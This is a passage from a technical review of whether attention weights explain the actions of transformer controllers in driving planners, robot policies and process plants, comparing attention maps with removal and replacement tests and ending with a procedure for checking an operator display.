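They suggest that attention favours the vehicle ahead because of the training data. PlanT 2.0 imitates PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following another car:

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

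Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead, $\Delta v$ the speed at which the gap is closing, and $s^*$ the gap the driver wants. The constants are a minimum gap $s_0$, a time gap $T$, and comfortable rates of acceleration $a$ and braking $b$.

With typical constants (2 metres, 1.5 seconds, 1 m/s² and 1.5 m/s²), a car doing 10 m/s on an empty 50 km/h road would accelerate at 0.73 m/s². A car 60 metres ahead at the same speed would reduce this only to 0.65 m/s². If the car ahead were stationary, the acceleration would be −0.20 m/s², so the follower would brake. If attention mostly follows position, it will select the car ahead in both cases, even though that car has little effect when it is moving at the same speed. This would explain the low precision.

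However, the expert also responds to other traffic. According to *DriveLM* (2023), PDM-Lite simulates the next two seconds and sets its target speed to zero if it predicts a collision with a vehicle that is neither the one ahead nor one approaching from behind. Imitating PDM-Lite should teach a planner to react to a car crossing its path, but following the vehicle ahead may be much more common in the data than stopping for crossing traffic. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez offer their explanation only as a possibility and did not test it by retraining the planner on a different expert.

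A planner may also pay high attention to an irrelevant car ahead because it has to read the car's speed to determine that it doesn't need to brake. Deleting the car may then change nothing, even though a change in its speed would greatly affect the plan, as with the middle reading in the three-reading example. A precision of 27.9% therefore doesn't mean that the remaining selections were spurious. One could check by keeping each selected car in place and lowering only its speed.

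### Redundant vehicles

In *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, from earlier in 2026, Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo had themselves described a weakness of removing objects one at a time. For example, a car is waiting to turn left at a T-junction while two others approach. If either approaching car is removed, the waiting car still can't turn because the other blocks it, so the test classifies both as irrelevant.

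They avoided this by starting with an empty road and adding one object at a time. Their tests used Autoware, an open-source driving system. In one example, adding a car that was about to turn across an intersection moved the planned positions by 6.1 metres on average. When the car was going to stop and yield, adding it did not change the plan.

Adding objects one at a time has the opposite weakness. Suppose a planner comes up behind a slow car. If the next lane is free, it overtakes without losing speed. A car in the next lane would not slow it down by itself either, but the two cars together do. The two methods give different results for planned speed in both scenes.

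| Scene | Removing one at a time | Adding one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Either oncoming car is enough to block the turn | Neither relevant | Both relevant |
| Only the two cars together slow the planner | Both relevant | Neither relevant |

A Shapley value for planned speed would credit both cars in both scenes, as it does with the duplicated pressure sensors.

The PlanT 2.0 study went back to removing vehicles one at a time, so it probably missed some relevant vehicles at busy intersections. If attention selected both oncoming cars at the T-junction, each would count as a false positive, lowering precision even though the selection was sensible. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez do not report how many scenes contained redundant vehicles like these.

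### Unfamiliar scenes and the noise floor

Removing a vehicle can also leave a scene unlike those in the training data. For *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), people marked every road user that influenced the driver in recorded traffic, and the researchers then deleted all the others. These deletions should not change the correct way to drive. Yet the error of several prediction models changed by 0.07 to 0.23 metres on average, or 25% to 38% of the original error.

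Roelofs and colleagues regard this as a fault in the models, which had come to rely on irrelevant road users. The emptier scenes may also have been unfamiliar to the models. In either case, the deletion changed the prediction, but this does not show that the model was avoiding the deleted road users. Training on scenes with randomly deleted irrelevant road users made the models more robust and should also make removal tests easier to interpret.

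PlanT 2.0 has faults that could make the results of a removal test misleading. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that it learned to brake before a parked car pulled out, probably because the row of parked cars in that CARLA scenario always has the same recognisable arrangement. Removing any of the cars might break the pattern and change the plan. The test would then mark that car as relevant, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the planner had predicted it would pull out.

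They found other shortcuts by making edits more specific than removal. When they moved roadworks from the planner's lane to the opposite lane, it still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they deleted the cones but left the warning sign, it planned to drive on as if nothing were there. A removal test alone would have shown that the cones mattered, but not that their position had little effect.

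The test misses effects smaller than the noise floor. The speed threshold of 2.0 m/s is 7.2 km/h, so a car that makes PlanT 2.0 slow from 50 to 44 km/h counts as irrelevant unless it also shifts the path by more than 1.5 metres. Some of attention's false positives may therefore be vehicles with real effects just below the threshold. Averaging the plan over 16 random orderings of the input, both with and without the object, would cut the noise to about a quarter if the variations are independent, and the speed threshold could then be about 0.5 m/s.

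These results also all come from one planner in one simulator, which supplied the exact position of every object. Each scene was a single moment, so the tests do not show whether a change in the plan would have altered the rest of the drive. The planner is good but well short of the expert it imitates. It scored 28.6 on a normalised driving scale on CARLA's long validation routes, and the expert scored 61.6.

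### Other driving models

Removing a vehicle is harder when the planner takes camera images, because someone has to edit the images convincingly. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports such a test on three models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. After the edit, the written reasoning no longer mentioned the removed object, but the planned path did not always follow the new reasoning. An explanation can therefore change correctly with the scene and still misdescribe the action.

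Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, intervene inside the network instead. They argue that heat maps show where a model focuses but not what it has learned to represent. They split the network's internal activations into components that people can name, suppress one component at a time and measure the effect on driving. Suppressing components linked to errors made the model better at avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights, which is evidence that those components affected the plan.

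By contrast, Wan, Li and Kusari (2024), in *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making*, infer causes from attention weights alone. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to drive on a simulated three-lane motorway. The agent's attention layer has two heads and distributes weight over its own car and up to six neighbours. As the agent moved one lane left, the weights on the leading car in that lane rose and the weights on the car in front fell. Wan and colleagues explain that the weights shifted because the agent needs to find a gap in the new lane.

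This is plausible, but the weights could follow the same pattern because they track distance and position, which shift during any lane change. Wan and colleagues found that the weight on the leading car in the target lane rose as that car got closer.

They then applied a causal discovery algorithm, which looks for statistical dependence between variables and draws a graph of possible causes. They concluded from the graphs that the agent's action depends causally on the vehicles in the target lane. But they ran the algorithm on the attention weights and did not include the steering and throttle commands. The seven weights in each head must also sum to 1, so when one weight rises, others must fall, even if the vehicles are unrelated.

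Their simulator makes a direct test easy, because one of the five numbers describing each vehicle indicates whether it is present. An engineer could remove the leading car in the target lane by setting all five of its numbers to zero, then check whether the steering changes. The engineer should then do the same for the following car, and for both together, in case either one is enough to delay the lane change.

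## A robot policy whose most attended tokens matter little

PlanT 2.0 often gave high attention to a car that did not affect its plan, but the car was still part of the traffic scene. In many transformers, the most attended token carries no information about the scene. It can be the start marker, which is the same in every input sequence. Such tokens are the attention sinks mentioned earlier, which pass on little content.

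*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks. It reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. In image transformers, sinks tend to be patches of plain background. One test described in the review counts a token as a sink if it receives more than 1,000 times the average attention. No token in an 89-token decision transformer could meet this test, because even a token that received all the attention would get only 89 times the average. Controllers with short histories therefore need a lower threshold.

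### Why a head needs somewhere to put its weight

The usual explanation for sinks is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to distribute all its weight even when no token is relevant. Suppose a head should contribute only after a pressure spike, and the history holds three readings with values 2, 4 and 6. Without a spike, all three readings score 0, so each gets a third of the weight and the head outputs 4 when it should output 0.

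Adding a fourth token with a score of 5 and a value of 0 gives the head a sink, which lets it output almost nothing when it isn't needed. The sink takes 98% of the weight, and the head's output falls to 0.08. If the middle reading then spikes and its score rises to 9, that reading takes 98% of the weight instead, and the output is 3.93.

The sink is the brightest cell in the idle head's map, but its content contributes nothing. As in the earlier valve example, masking it would still change the output, returning it to 4.0. Removing the sink from the map and rescaling the other weights would also mislead, because the map would then show a head averaging three readings equally.

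*ReLIC* (Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) builds such a sink into a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy steers a simulated robot through unfamiliar houses in search of small objects, and its history can hold up to 64,000 steps of camera images. Successive images are often nearly the same, so a head may have no new information to attend to. Each attention layer therefore has one extra learned key, paired with a value of zero.

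Some heads in the trained policy put all their attention weight on the sink and so output zero. One head did this during the robot's first episode in a house and later moved its weight to the observations. This head may retrieve memories of earlier episodes, which would explain why it output zero during the first, but Elawady and colleagues did not test this by editing the history.

A head with all its weight on a zero vector passes on nothing at that step, whatever the rest of the network does. The attention map can therefore reliably show that a head is not carrying the observations' content, if the head gives the observations near-zero weight and their value vectors are not very large.

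The policy with the sink reached a 90% success rate after 200 million training steps, while the policy without it was below 40% at that point and at 64% after 300 million. The sink mattered less in a simple gridworld than in tasks with camera images. These figures come from separately trained networks, so they show only that a sink helps learning.

### The first and last action tokens of π0.5

Zheng and colleagues tested whether heavily attended tokens in one version of the robot policy π0.5 behave like sinks. They used five simulated kitchen tasks: closing a fridge, opening a cabinet, opening a drawer, moving an object from a counter to a cabinet, and turning on a microwave.

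π0.5 plans 50 actions at a time, each with its own token. It starts from random noise and refines all 50 together in ten steps. At each step, every action token can attend to the start token, the camera images, the instruction and all 50 action tokens. The robot carries out the first five actions, and the policy then makes a new plan.

Earlier researchers had noticed that the first and last action tokens attract extra attention and called them "radial action sinks". On average, the two tokens together receive 5.4% of the attention that goes to action tokens, slightly more than the 4.0% an even split would give them.

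Position encoding produces this excess. π0.5 rotates each query and key through angles proportional to the token's position. If $R_p$ is the rotation for position $p$, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$, before scaling, is

$$(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\,k_j)$$

so a token's attention can change with its position even if its content stays the same. In the first layer, midway through refinement, the two end tokens received 7.6% of the attention. Removing the rotation brought them down to 4.0%. When the researchers instead assigned the end positions to two tokens from the middle, those tokens received 7.3% and the original end tokens 3.3%.

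In deeper layers, the vectors already reflected the effect of position. Removing the rotation in the thirteenth layer alone hardly changed the end tokens' share, which stayed above 15% at that stage of refinement. Also removing it from the action tokens in all earlier layers lowered the share to 4.0%. In the last refinement step, the share was still about 6% after the same edit, so position may not explain all of the excess there.

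The end tokens' value vectors are about as long as those of other action tokens, unlike those of a sink, which are short. The end tokens contribute about 50% more than the average action token under norm-weighted attention, which counts both attention and vector length. Raw attention and norm-weighted attention would therefore both mark them as slightly more important than average.

The researchers then edited pairs of tokens in every layer and ran 50 episodes of each task. They replaced a value by keeping its length but giving it the direction of the corresponding value from another observation. The table numbers the actions from 1 to 50.

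| Edit | Successes in 250 episodes | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 113 | – |
| Actions 1 and 50 masked | 121 | +3.2 |
| Actions 1 and 50, values zeroed | 120 | +2.8 |
| Actions 1 and 50, values replaced | 104 | −3.6 |
| Actions 3 and 4, values replaced | 42 | −28.4 |
| Actions 3 and 5, values replaced | 50 | −25.2 |

Masking the end tokens or zeroing their values did not measurably reduce success. Replacing their values with ones from two other observations lowered success by 7.2 and 3.2 points, so wrong content there probably does a little harm. Wrong content in two interior tokens did far more harm, cutting successes from 34 to 1 on the task of moving an object to the cabinet.

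The size of the change in the robot's actions did not predict this damage. On fixed observations, zeroing the end tokens changed the five executed actions by an average of 0.021 in the policy's units, while replacing the values of actions 3 and 4 changed them by only 0.006. A test that measured only the change in actions would have ranked the end tokens as more important.

The difference in this comparison could come from execution as well as position, because the robot carries out actions 3, 4 and 5 but never action 50. Replacing values for two interior actions that the robot never carries out, such as 25 and 26, would help separate the effects of execution and position. The researchers also did not mask or zero the interior tokens. The large losses show that misleading content there is harmful, but the policy might still work if that content were missing.

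The averages also hide differences between tasks. Replacing the end tokens' values lowered success by 18 points on the cabinet and raised it by 14 on the drawer. Even two runs of the unedited policy gave different results on 7% to 11% of episodes, because the graphics processor does not always add numbers in the same order. The table therefore compares each edit with the unedited policy in the same run.

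### The start token

The start token fits the description of a sink much better. In 12 of the 18 layers, it receives more attention than all the image tokens together and more than all the language tokens together. In the second layer, it gets 78% of the attention, while the language tokens get 11%. But its value vector has a length of only 0.73, compared with a median of 6.19 for language tokens. Multiplying attention by length gives a rough estimate of contribution, which is 0.57 for the start token and up to 0.69 for the language tokens if their vectors all point the same way.

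Zheng and colleagues also edited this token and measured how much the whole 50-action plan changed, keeping the starting noise the same. Replacing the token's value with one from another observation changed the plan by a median of 0.003. Zeroing the value changed the plan by 0.238. For comparison, two plans made from different random noise differed by about 0.33.

So the start token passes on almost the same vector in every scene, and removing that vector strongly affects the rest of the network. This is what we would expect if later layers rely on a nearly constant vector, which was one possible explanation for Hopper's losses without attention. The start token carries no information about where the drawer handle is, but it still affects how the robot moves.

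Masking the token changed the plan by only 0.036, much less than zeroing its value did. Within individual layers, however, masking disturbed the output about twice as much as zeroing did, on average. This is the opposite of what would happen if the tokens that gained the masked token's weight supplied a similar vector. The researchers don't know why the larger disturbance led to a smaller change in the plan.

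Zeroing the value also improved the robot's performance. Successes rose from 107 to 140 in one run of 250 episodes (13.2 percentage points) and from 114 to 129 in another (6.0 points). The second gain is only borderline evidence by itself (p = 0.058), but the same edit raised successes from 99 to 118 on five other tasks, such as opening the fridge and turning off the microwave.

Speed may explain part of the gain. An episode counts as a success only if the robot finishes within a time limit. In the second run, the robot finished sooner with the value zeroed, taking 393 steps instead of 443 in episodes where it succeeded both ways. The fridge task accounted for much of the gain in both runs, while the pick-and-place task took about as long as before and showed no gain. The researchers do not settle on a cause, because a relation they found between the start token's value and the size of the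 actions did not appear in a second version of the policy.

SmolVLA, another robot policy, has no start token, and its most attended input outside the action tokens carries the robot's joint state. Replacing that input's value with one from another example changed the plan about as much as changing the random noise did. The test was small and used made-up observations and no complete episodes, but it suggests that the most attended token carries current sensor data in SmolVLA, while it is nearly constant in the first policy.

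### Attention that has to be in the right place

Although the end tokens matter little, attention among the action tokens is essential to π0.5. Zheng and colleagues showed this by changing how each action token divides its attention among the 50 action tokens, while keeping its attention to the images, the instruction and the start token the same.

One edit gave all 50 tokens equal weight. Another imposed a fixed pattern in which the weight depends only on how far apart two actions are in the plan. The researchers estimated this pattern separately for each head and layer from two tasks and tested it on a third. They also scrambled the pattern by assigning its weights to the wrong distances or to the wrong tokens. The table gives results for 150 episodes of the drawer, microwave and fridge tasks. The last column, measured on a separate set of plans, shows how much the 50 actions differed from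 one another relative to the original policy.

| Attention among action tokens | Success rate | Variation within a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.7% | 1.00 |
| Fixed pattern from other tasks | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Weights at wrong distances | 3.3% | 0.19 |
| Weights on wrong tokens | 4.0% | 0.10 |
| Equal weights | 4.0% | 0.02 |

Equal weights do so much damage because they average out the differences between tokens. Suppose three action tokens hold planned speeds of 1, 2 and 3. If each is replaced by an equal average of all three, every speed becomes 2 and the plan is lost. With a weight of 0.8 on itself and 0.1 on each of the others, the speeds become 1.3, 2.0 and 2.7, which keeps most of the plan. Blocking the second and third tokens from reading the first would raise their speeds only to 2.1 and 2.9. Preserving the plan therefore depends on how the weights are arranged, even though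 neither of those tokens depends much on the first. Residual connections slow this levelling in π0.5, but its attention layers run many times for each plan.

The scrambled patterns show that success depended on which tokens received the weights as well as on the sizes of the weights. When the researchers put the weights on the wrong tokens, each action token's attention stayed as uneven as under the fixed pattern, but success fell to 4%.

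The policy kept working with the fixed pattern, even though the attention map among the action tokens would then look the same in every scene, whether the drawer was open or shut. Information about the drawer reaches the robot's movements through the value vectors and the attention to the images. An operator would learn nothing from this part of the map about why the arm moved left, although the robot would almost always fail without a suitable pattern.

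Fixed attention patterns do not always preserve the policy's performance. A pattern estimated from all three tasks lowered successes from 23 to 14 out of 50 on the cabinet task and from 34 to 21 on the pick-and-place task. Either these tasks need a different fixed pattern, or the policy has to adjust its attention to the scene.

### A change that the attention maps miss

Behaviour can also change while the attention maps stay much the same. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, modified π0.5 while it was running, without retraining it. In the last six layers, they replaced what each layer adds to the residual path, $\Delta h^k$, with a running average across layers:

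$$m^k = \beta\, m^{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\Delta h^k, \qquad h^k = h^{k-1} + m^k$$

The weight $\beta$ varied between 0.25 and 0.55. It was higher when the robot moved steadily and lower when its motion changed abruptly, for instance as it turned its gripper.

The researchers tested how strongly the policy responded to the object it had to handle by covering that object in the camera image with the image's average colour. The relative change in the action expert's internal vectors at the last layer was 0.056 in the original policy and 0.087 in the modified one. Covering a similar area of background had a smaller effect in both policies.

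Average success rose only from 48.2% to 50.1%, but on tasks with altered goals or target objects it rose from 6.8% to 18.8%. Three of the other four test sets showed small declines. Yet the attention maps looked alike with and without the modification, and the share of attention on the object stayed close to its original value in every layer.

The design explains part of this similarity. Layer 13 is the first to use the running average, and it computes its attention before adding the average to the residual path. Within a single pass, the modification therefore can't change the attention maps of layer 13 or any earlier layer. It could have changed the later maps, but the two that Zhao and colleagues show, from layers 16 and 18, also look similar. Someone monitoring only the policy's attention would probably have missed the change.

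Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, propose scoring image regions by intervention instead. Their method blurs random sets of regions and records how far the action moves each time. The score of region $r$ is

$$S(r) = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(1-m_k(r)\big)\,\lVert \hat a_k - a\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of random masks, $p$ the chance that a region stays sharp, $m_k(r)$ is 1 if mask $k$ leaves the region sharp and 0 if it blurs it, $a$ is the original action and $\hat a_k$ the action after blurring. Because each mask hides several regions, the method can detect duplicated cues that removing one region at a time would miss.

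Random blurring also gives nonzero scores to regions that don't matter. If the robot needs only one of two cues and each region has a 50% chance of being blurred, each cue scores half the full effect on average. An irrelevant region scores a quarter, because masks that blur it sometimes blur both cues too. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing regions than for deciding whether a single region matters.

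### When high attention does track effect

In other experiments, attention has fallen on inputs that mattered. *VLA-Trace* examined a version of π0.5 trained on simulated tabletop tasks and found that about 63% of its attention to the images fell on the robot and the relevant objects. Covering the target object with background lowered the success rate by 76 points on average, more than any other way of covering part of the image. The match between attention and importance was rough, however, because the most attended tenth of the image overlapped only modestly with the robot and objects, and covering the background also lowered the success rate.

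In one example from *Encoded but Not in Control*, attention matched the robot's mistake. The researchers changed the instruction from picking up the tomato sauce to picking up the barbecue sauce, also on the table. Attention from the words naming the target stayed on the tomato sauce, and π0.5 still picked up the tomato sauce. The attention map was a better guide to the robot's choice here than the instruction. This is only one example, and the researchers do not claim that the attention caused the mistake.

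The most carefully controlled evidence comes from a model that answers questions about images. In *VAttnPO*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 1,429 responses in which the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. They gave the model the correct answer and marked the 20% of the image it then attended to most. They then ranked the tokens in each response's reasoning by the share of their attention to the image that fell in the marked area.

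The researchers hid the top-ranked 15% of these tokens from all later tokens and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. They repeated this with equal numbers of low-ranked tokens, random tokens, and tokens from similar positions in the response. Hiding the top-ranked tokens lowered the probability the most. The average difference between hiding them and hiding tokens from similar positions was 0.85 standard deviations. If the differences followed a normal distribution, the top-ranked tokens would have had the larger effect in about 80% of these comparisons.

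This is good evidence that attention can indicate how much a token affects the output, since the comparison with tokens at similar positions makes it unlikely that the top-ranked tokens mattered only because they came late. But the researchers ranked reasoning tokens by the attention they gave to the image, while the sink experiments concern the attention that tokens receive. They also masked the reasoning tokens and not the image patches, so they did not test whether the most attended patches mattered most. Some top-ranked tokens may have named the object the question was about, in which case masking them would remove part of the answer from the text.

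## Attention over sensor histories in process plants

Engineers have built transformer controllers for ventilation systems, reservoirs and evaporators, mostly in simulation, and judge them by energy use, output or tracking error. A limited search found no plant or building controller whose attention map anyone had tested by intervention. An engineer who wants to trust a display like the one beside the steam valve in the opening example would therefore have to run the tests. This is harder than removing a car from a traffic scene because sensor readings change slowly and depend on one another.

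### Controllers and prediction models

In *HVAC-DPT*, Berkes (2024) trained a GPT-2 transformer to set the minimum opening of the air dampers in each zone of a building. It takes as input six current values, such as temperature, humidity and occupancy, and earlier states, actions and rewards from the same building. In a simulated year in an unfamiliar building, it used 45% less energy than holding the dampers half open. Al Sayed, Boodi and colleagues (2025) gave a transformer 24 hours of readings from a simulated university amphitheatre. Across four climates, their controller used 40% less energy than a version with a recurrent network and 74% less than one with a feed-forward network. The recurrent network also takes sequences as input, so access to history can't explain the 40% difference.

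Busetto, Breschi and colleagues (2024), in *One controller to rule them all*, used a transformer to control a simulated evaporator. The transformer reads up to 100 seconds of tracking errors (the setpoint minus the measured product composition) and its own past control inputs. During training, the evaporator's 19 physical constants varied at random by up to 5%, so that one controller would work across that range of evaporators without retraining.

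An old reading can matter to a transformer controller because it gives a reason to act now or because it shows how strongly this particular evaporator responds. A high attention weight on a reading from forty seconds ago could reflect either use. To tell them apart, an engineer could keep the current readings and substitute a history from an evaporator with different constants.

Busetto and colleagues also added an output layer with proportional, integral and derivative terms, the three parts of a standard industrial controller. The integral term adds up values over time, so some of the history could reach the action without appearing in the attention weights for the latest reading.

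*Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) uses attention to tune the controller of a two-joint arm. Friction in the joints depends on an internal state that fades over time and that no sensor measures, so the arm's recent motion provides information that its current position and velocity don't. The attention layer reads a short window of this motion and sets the gains of a conventional controller, which then computes the torques. An attention map could explain at most the gains, because the current position and velocity also affect the torques directly.

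When the friction state lasted longest, four of ten training runs either diverged or produced a controller that behaved the same regardless of the arm's load. The attention map of such a controller could still look normal.

Attention in a plant controller can run over parts of the system instead of over time. In *Multiobjective Hydropower Reservoir Operation Optimization with Transformer-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) planned releases from Lake Mead and Lake Powell with a network that attends to reservoirs and residential areas. They write that attention effectively extracts information from both, and report 10% more electricity and 4% more water revenue than a leading alternative. These figures measure the quality of the plan, not whether the attention weights explain it. One could test whether a residential area affected a release by changing that area's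 demand and running the planner again.

In *ThermoLLM* (2026), a language model chooses heating and cooling setpoints for five zones. Its prompt gives the recent history as text, so an attention map would cover words and digits, and a single temperature could take up several cells.

Other transformers in control systems only make predictions. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling system in which a small transformer forecasts temperatures and a separate recurrent network recommends valve positions. The transformer attends across the hotel's cooling units at a single moment, so its attention map has no time axis. The valve network doesn't yet use the forecasts as an input, so the map can't explain the recommended valve positions.

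*End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (Xu, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer to model how a house responds to heating, then uses that model to help train a separate policy. The trained policy can choose actions without running the transformer, so there may be no attention map when it acts.

Similar work exists for chemical processes. *In-Context Learning for System Identification* (2026) adapts a transformer to a simulated stirred-tank reactor to predict a concentration from coolant flow. *CrystalGPT* (2023) applies time-series transformers to the prediction and control of crystallisation. An attention map from a prediction model can at best explain the forecast. If an optimiser then uses the forecast to choose an action, the map does not show how the optimiser made that choice.

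Attention weights can also be useful without explaining anything. In *Catch You if Pay Attention*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues use them to estimate when an attacker began falsifying sensor data. Their network learns to predict the next readings during normal operation, and they observed that its attention scores fluctuate sharply once an attack starts. This method requires only that the weights change reliably when the data become false, so a high weight doesn't have to identify the cause of an action.

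### A tank with two possible controllers

Suppose a controller keeps the level in a tank at 50% by adjusting an outlet valve. It averages four level readings, weighted by attention, and opens the valve by 2 percentage points for each percentage point the average is above 50%. The readings, from oldest to newest, are 50.0, 50.1, 50.2 and 50.3%.

Controller A gives these readings weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its weighted average is 0.06 points above the setpoint, so it opens the valve by 0.12 points. Controller B uses weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 and opens the valve by 0.48 points. The attention maps are mirror images, but the valve moves differ by only 0.36 points, which would be within a tolerance of 0.5.

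| Level readings (%) | Move by A | Move by B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0, 50.1, 50.2, 50.3 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 50, 50, 50, 60 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| 50, 50, 50, 51 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 50, 50, 51, 51 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 50, 51, 51, 51 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 51, 51, 51, 51 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

When the level rises steadily by $s$ points per reading, the difference depends on how old the readings are on average. With $\bar k$ as the attention-weighted age, counted in readings before the newest one,

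$$\Delta = 2s\,(\bar k_A - \bar k_B) = 2 \times 0.1 \times (2.4 - 0.6) = 0.36$$

At a constant level the difference is zero, so steady operation couldn't distinguish the two controllers. A level sensor that always reads one point too high wouldn't distinguish them either, because each set of weights sums to one and both controllers would open the valve 2 points further.

A sudden reading of 60% clearly distinguishes the controllers, because A responds with a move of 2 points and B with a move of 14. But a large tank can't fill by 10 points between readings, so this jump would probably be a sensor fault, and B would respond to the fault seven times as strongly as A. If the level instead rises by a more realistic 1 point and stays at 51%, the controllers differ by 1.2 points for three readings and then agree again, so an engineer who samples the plant later would miss the difference.

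The jump to 60% also shows how an accurate attention map can mislead, even in a controller this simple. Controller A gives 70% of its attention to the oldest reading, which is exactly at the setpoint and contributes nothing to the move. The newest reading gets 10% and accounts for the entire 2-point move. The weights correctly show how strongly A would respond to a 1-point change in each reading, but the actual move also depends on how far each reading is from the setpoint.

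### Readings that move together

Plants often have duplicate sensors. Suppose the tank has two level sensors, each with its own token, and the controller gives them 60% of its attention in total. While the sensors agree, the valve opens by the same amount whether the first gets all of this attention or each gets half. If the first sensor drifts 2 points too high, the valve opens 2.4 points too far if that sensor gets all of the attention and 1.2 points too far if it gets half. Only data in which the sensors disagree can show how much the controller relies on each.

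Physical laws link other readings. In the evaporator simulated by Busetto and colleagues, the liquid's temperature in degrees Celsius follows from the pressure $P$ in kilopascals and the composition $X$ in per cent:

$$T = 0.5616\,P + 0.3126\,X + 48.43$$

If the pressure rises by 10 kPa and the composition stays the same, the temperature must rise by 5.6 °C. Raising only the pressure reading in a test therefore produces a combination of readings that is physically impossible in a working evaporator, which is appropriate only if the test is meant to imitate a faulty pressure sensor.

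Many readings are also missing. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) uses two years of data from a treatment plant in which 43% of values were missing and samples arrived between 1 and 20 minutes apart. Standard transformers expect evenly spaced data, so engineers often fill the gaps by repeating the last reading. A reading repeated for 20 minutes fills 20 one-minute tokens, and a high attention weight can fall on a minute when the sensor recorded nothing.

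Ali and colleagues' forecaster instead fills gaps with a running average of earlier readings from the same time of day. A high attention weight on "five minutes ago" could then fall on a value computed from temperatures on previous days.

### Dead time and feedback

Dead time is the delay between an action and its first effect on a reading. If opening a steam valve takes $d$ minutes to affect the temperature measured downstream, the process behaves like

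$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\, a_{t-d})$$

The current reading $x_t$ is then not enough to choose the best action, because the last $d$ actions have not yet affected it. Suppose the dead time is six minutes and a controller opens the valve 2 points further every minute while the temperature is low. If it ignored its past actions, it would open the valve by 12 points before the first move had any effect.

Zhang and colleagues describe how a transformer can compress past observations and actions into a substitute for the state that the sensors don't fully measure. This is one reason to give a plant controller a history. In a plant with long dead time, heavy attention to past actions could therefore be a good sign. The window also has to be long enough to include both an action and its effect, which a 20-minute window can't do in a plant with 30 minutes of dead time.

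Feedback creates another difficulty, because the controller affects the readings it later receives. When a room is hot, its controller opens the cooling valve, so hot rooms and open valves occur together in the log even though opening the valve cools the room. Ali and colleagues first trained their valve controller on a model that looked up similar situations in the log. For some units, the model had learned this correlation instead of the valve's real effect, and for most others, the valve had no effect in the model. They then trained the controller directly on recorded transitions instead. An attention map could not have revealed the problem, because a large weight between a valve token and a temperature token can occur whether the valve affects the temperature or the temperature affects the valve.

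Good control also hides disturbances. If the inflow to the tank rises and the controller opens the outlet valve promptly, the level barely moves, and the valve's past positions may be the clearest record of the higher inflow.

### Copying the last action

A controller trained by imitation can also attend to past actions because it has merely learned to repeat the last one, which researchers call copycat behaviour. Repetition gives accurate predictions on most logs because each action closely resembles the one before it.

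Water pumps are an extreme case. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022) includes three years of one-minute records from a human-operated water facility and explains that schedules must avoid frequent switching to protect the pumps. If the operators switched a pump four times a day, a network that always repeated the previous minute's action would be right 99.7% of the time without using the tank level. If that network controlled the pump, it would never switch it.

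The attention map of such a network might accurately show that the last action received the most weight. An operator could still misinterpret the map, for example by taking that weight as evidence that the controller was allowing for water already on its way.

Many ordinary controllers calculate each new valve position by adding a correction to the last one, so strong dependence on the last action doesn't prove that a controller is just copying it. A better test keeps the past actions fixed and changes the sensor readings. For example, an engineer could take a history in which the pump is off and edit the tank level readings so that they fall towards the safe minimum. A sound controller should switch the pump on before the level reaches that minimum, but one that copies its last action would leave it off.

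Records of steady operation can also hide a controller's weaknesses. Smith, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?*, trained a transformer to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart by imitating an expert controller. The transformer stabilised 86% of the test systems when they added random disturbances to the expert's demonstrations, but 5% without them, because small errors led to situations for which the demonstrations included no examples of recovery. Logs from a well-run plant may contain equally few recoveries, and testing the controller on more of the same logs would not reveal the weakness.

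### A test for an operator display

Suppose the steam-valve display divides the last 30 minutes into six segments and colours them by attention. Its implied claim is that brighter segments mattered more to the recommended move. An engineer could test this with recorded histories and a simulator, without experimenting on the running column:

1. Remove all attention and compare the recommended moves at 200 recorded moments, many of them during disturbances.
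2. Restore attention, then replace one segment at a time with realistic readings from another occasion.
3. Change physically linked sensors together, and change single sensors separately to imitate faults.
4. Allow for dead time when an edit would have changed later readings.
5. Compare the sizes of the changes in the recommended move with the attention ranks.
6. Repeat the test at operating points that the training data did not cover.

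Removing attention requires only one extra calculation per moment. As with the locomotion controllers, the test can stop there if the controller's moves stay within tolerance and the tested moments include disturbances.

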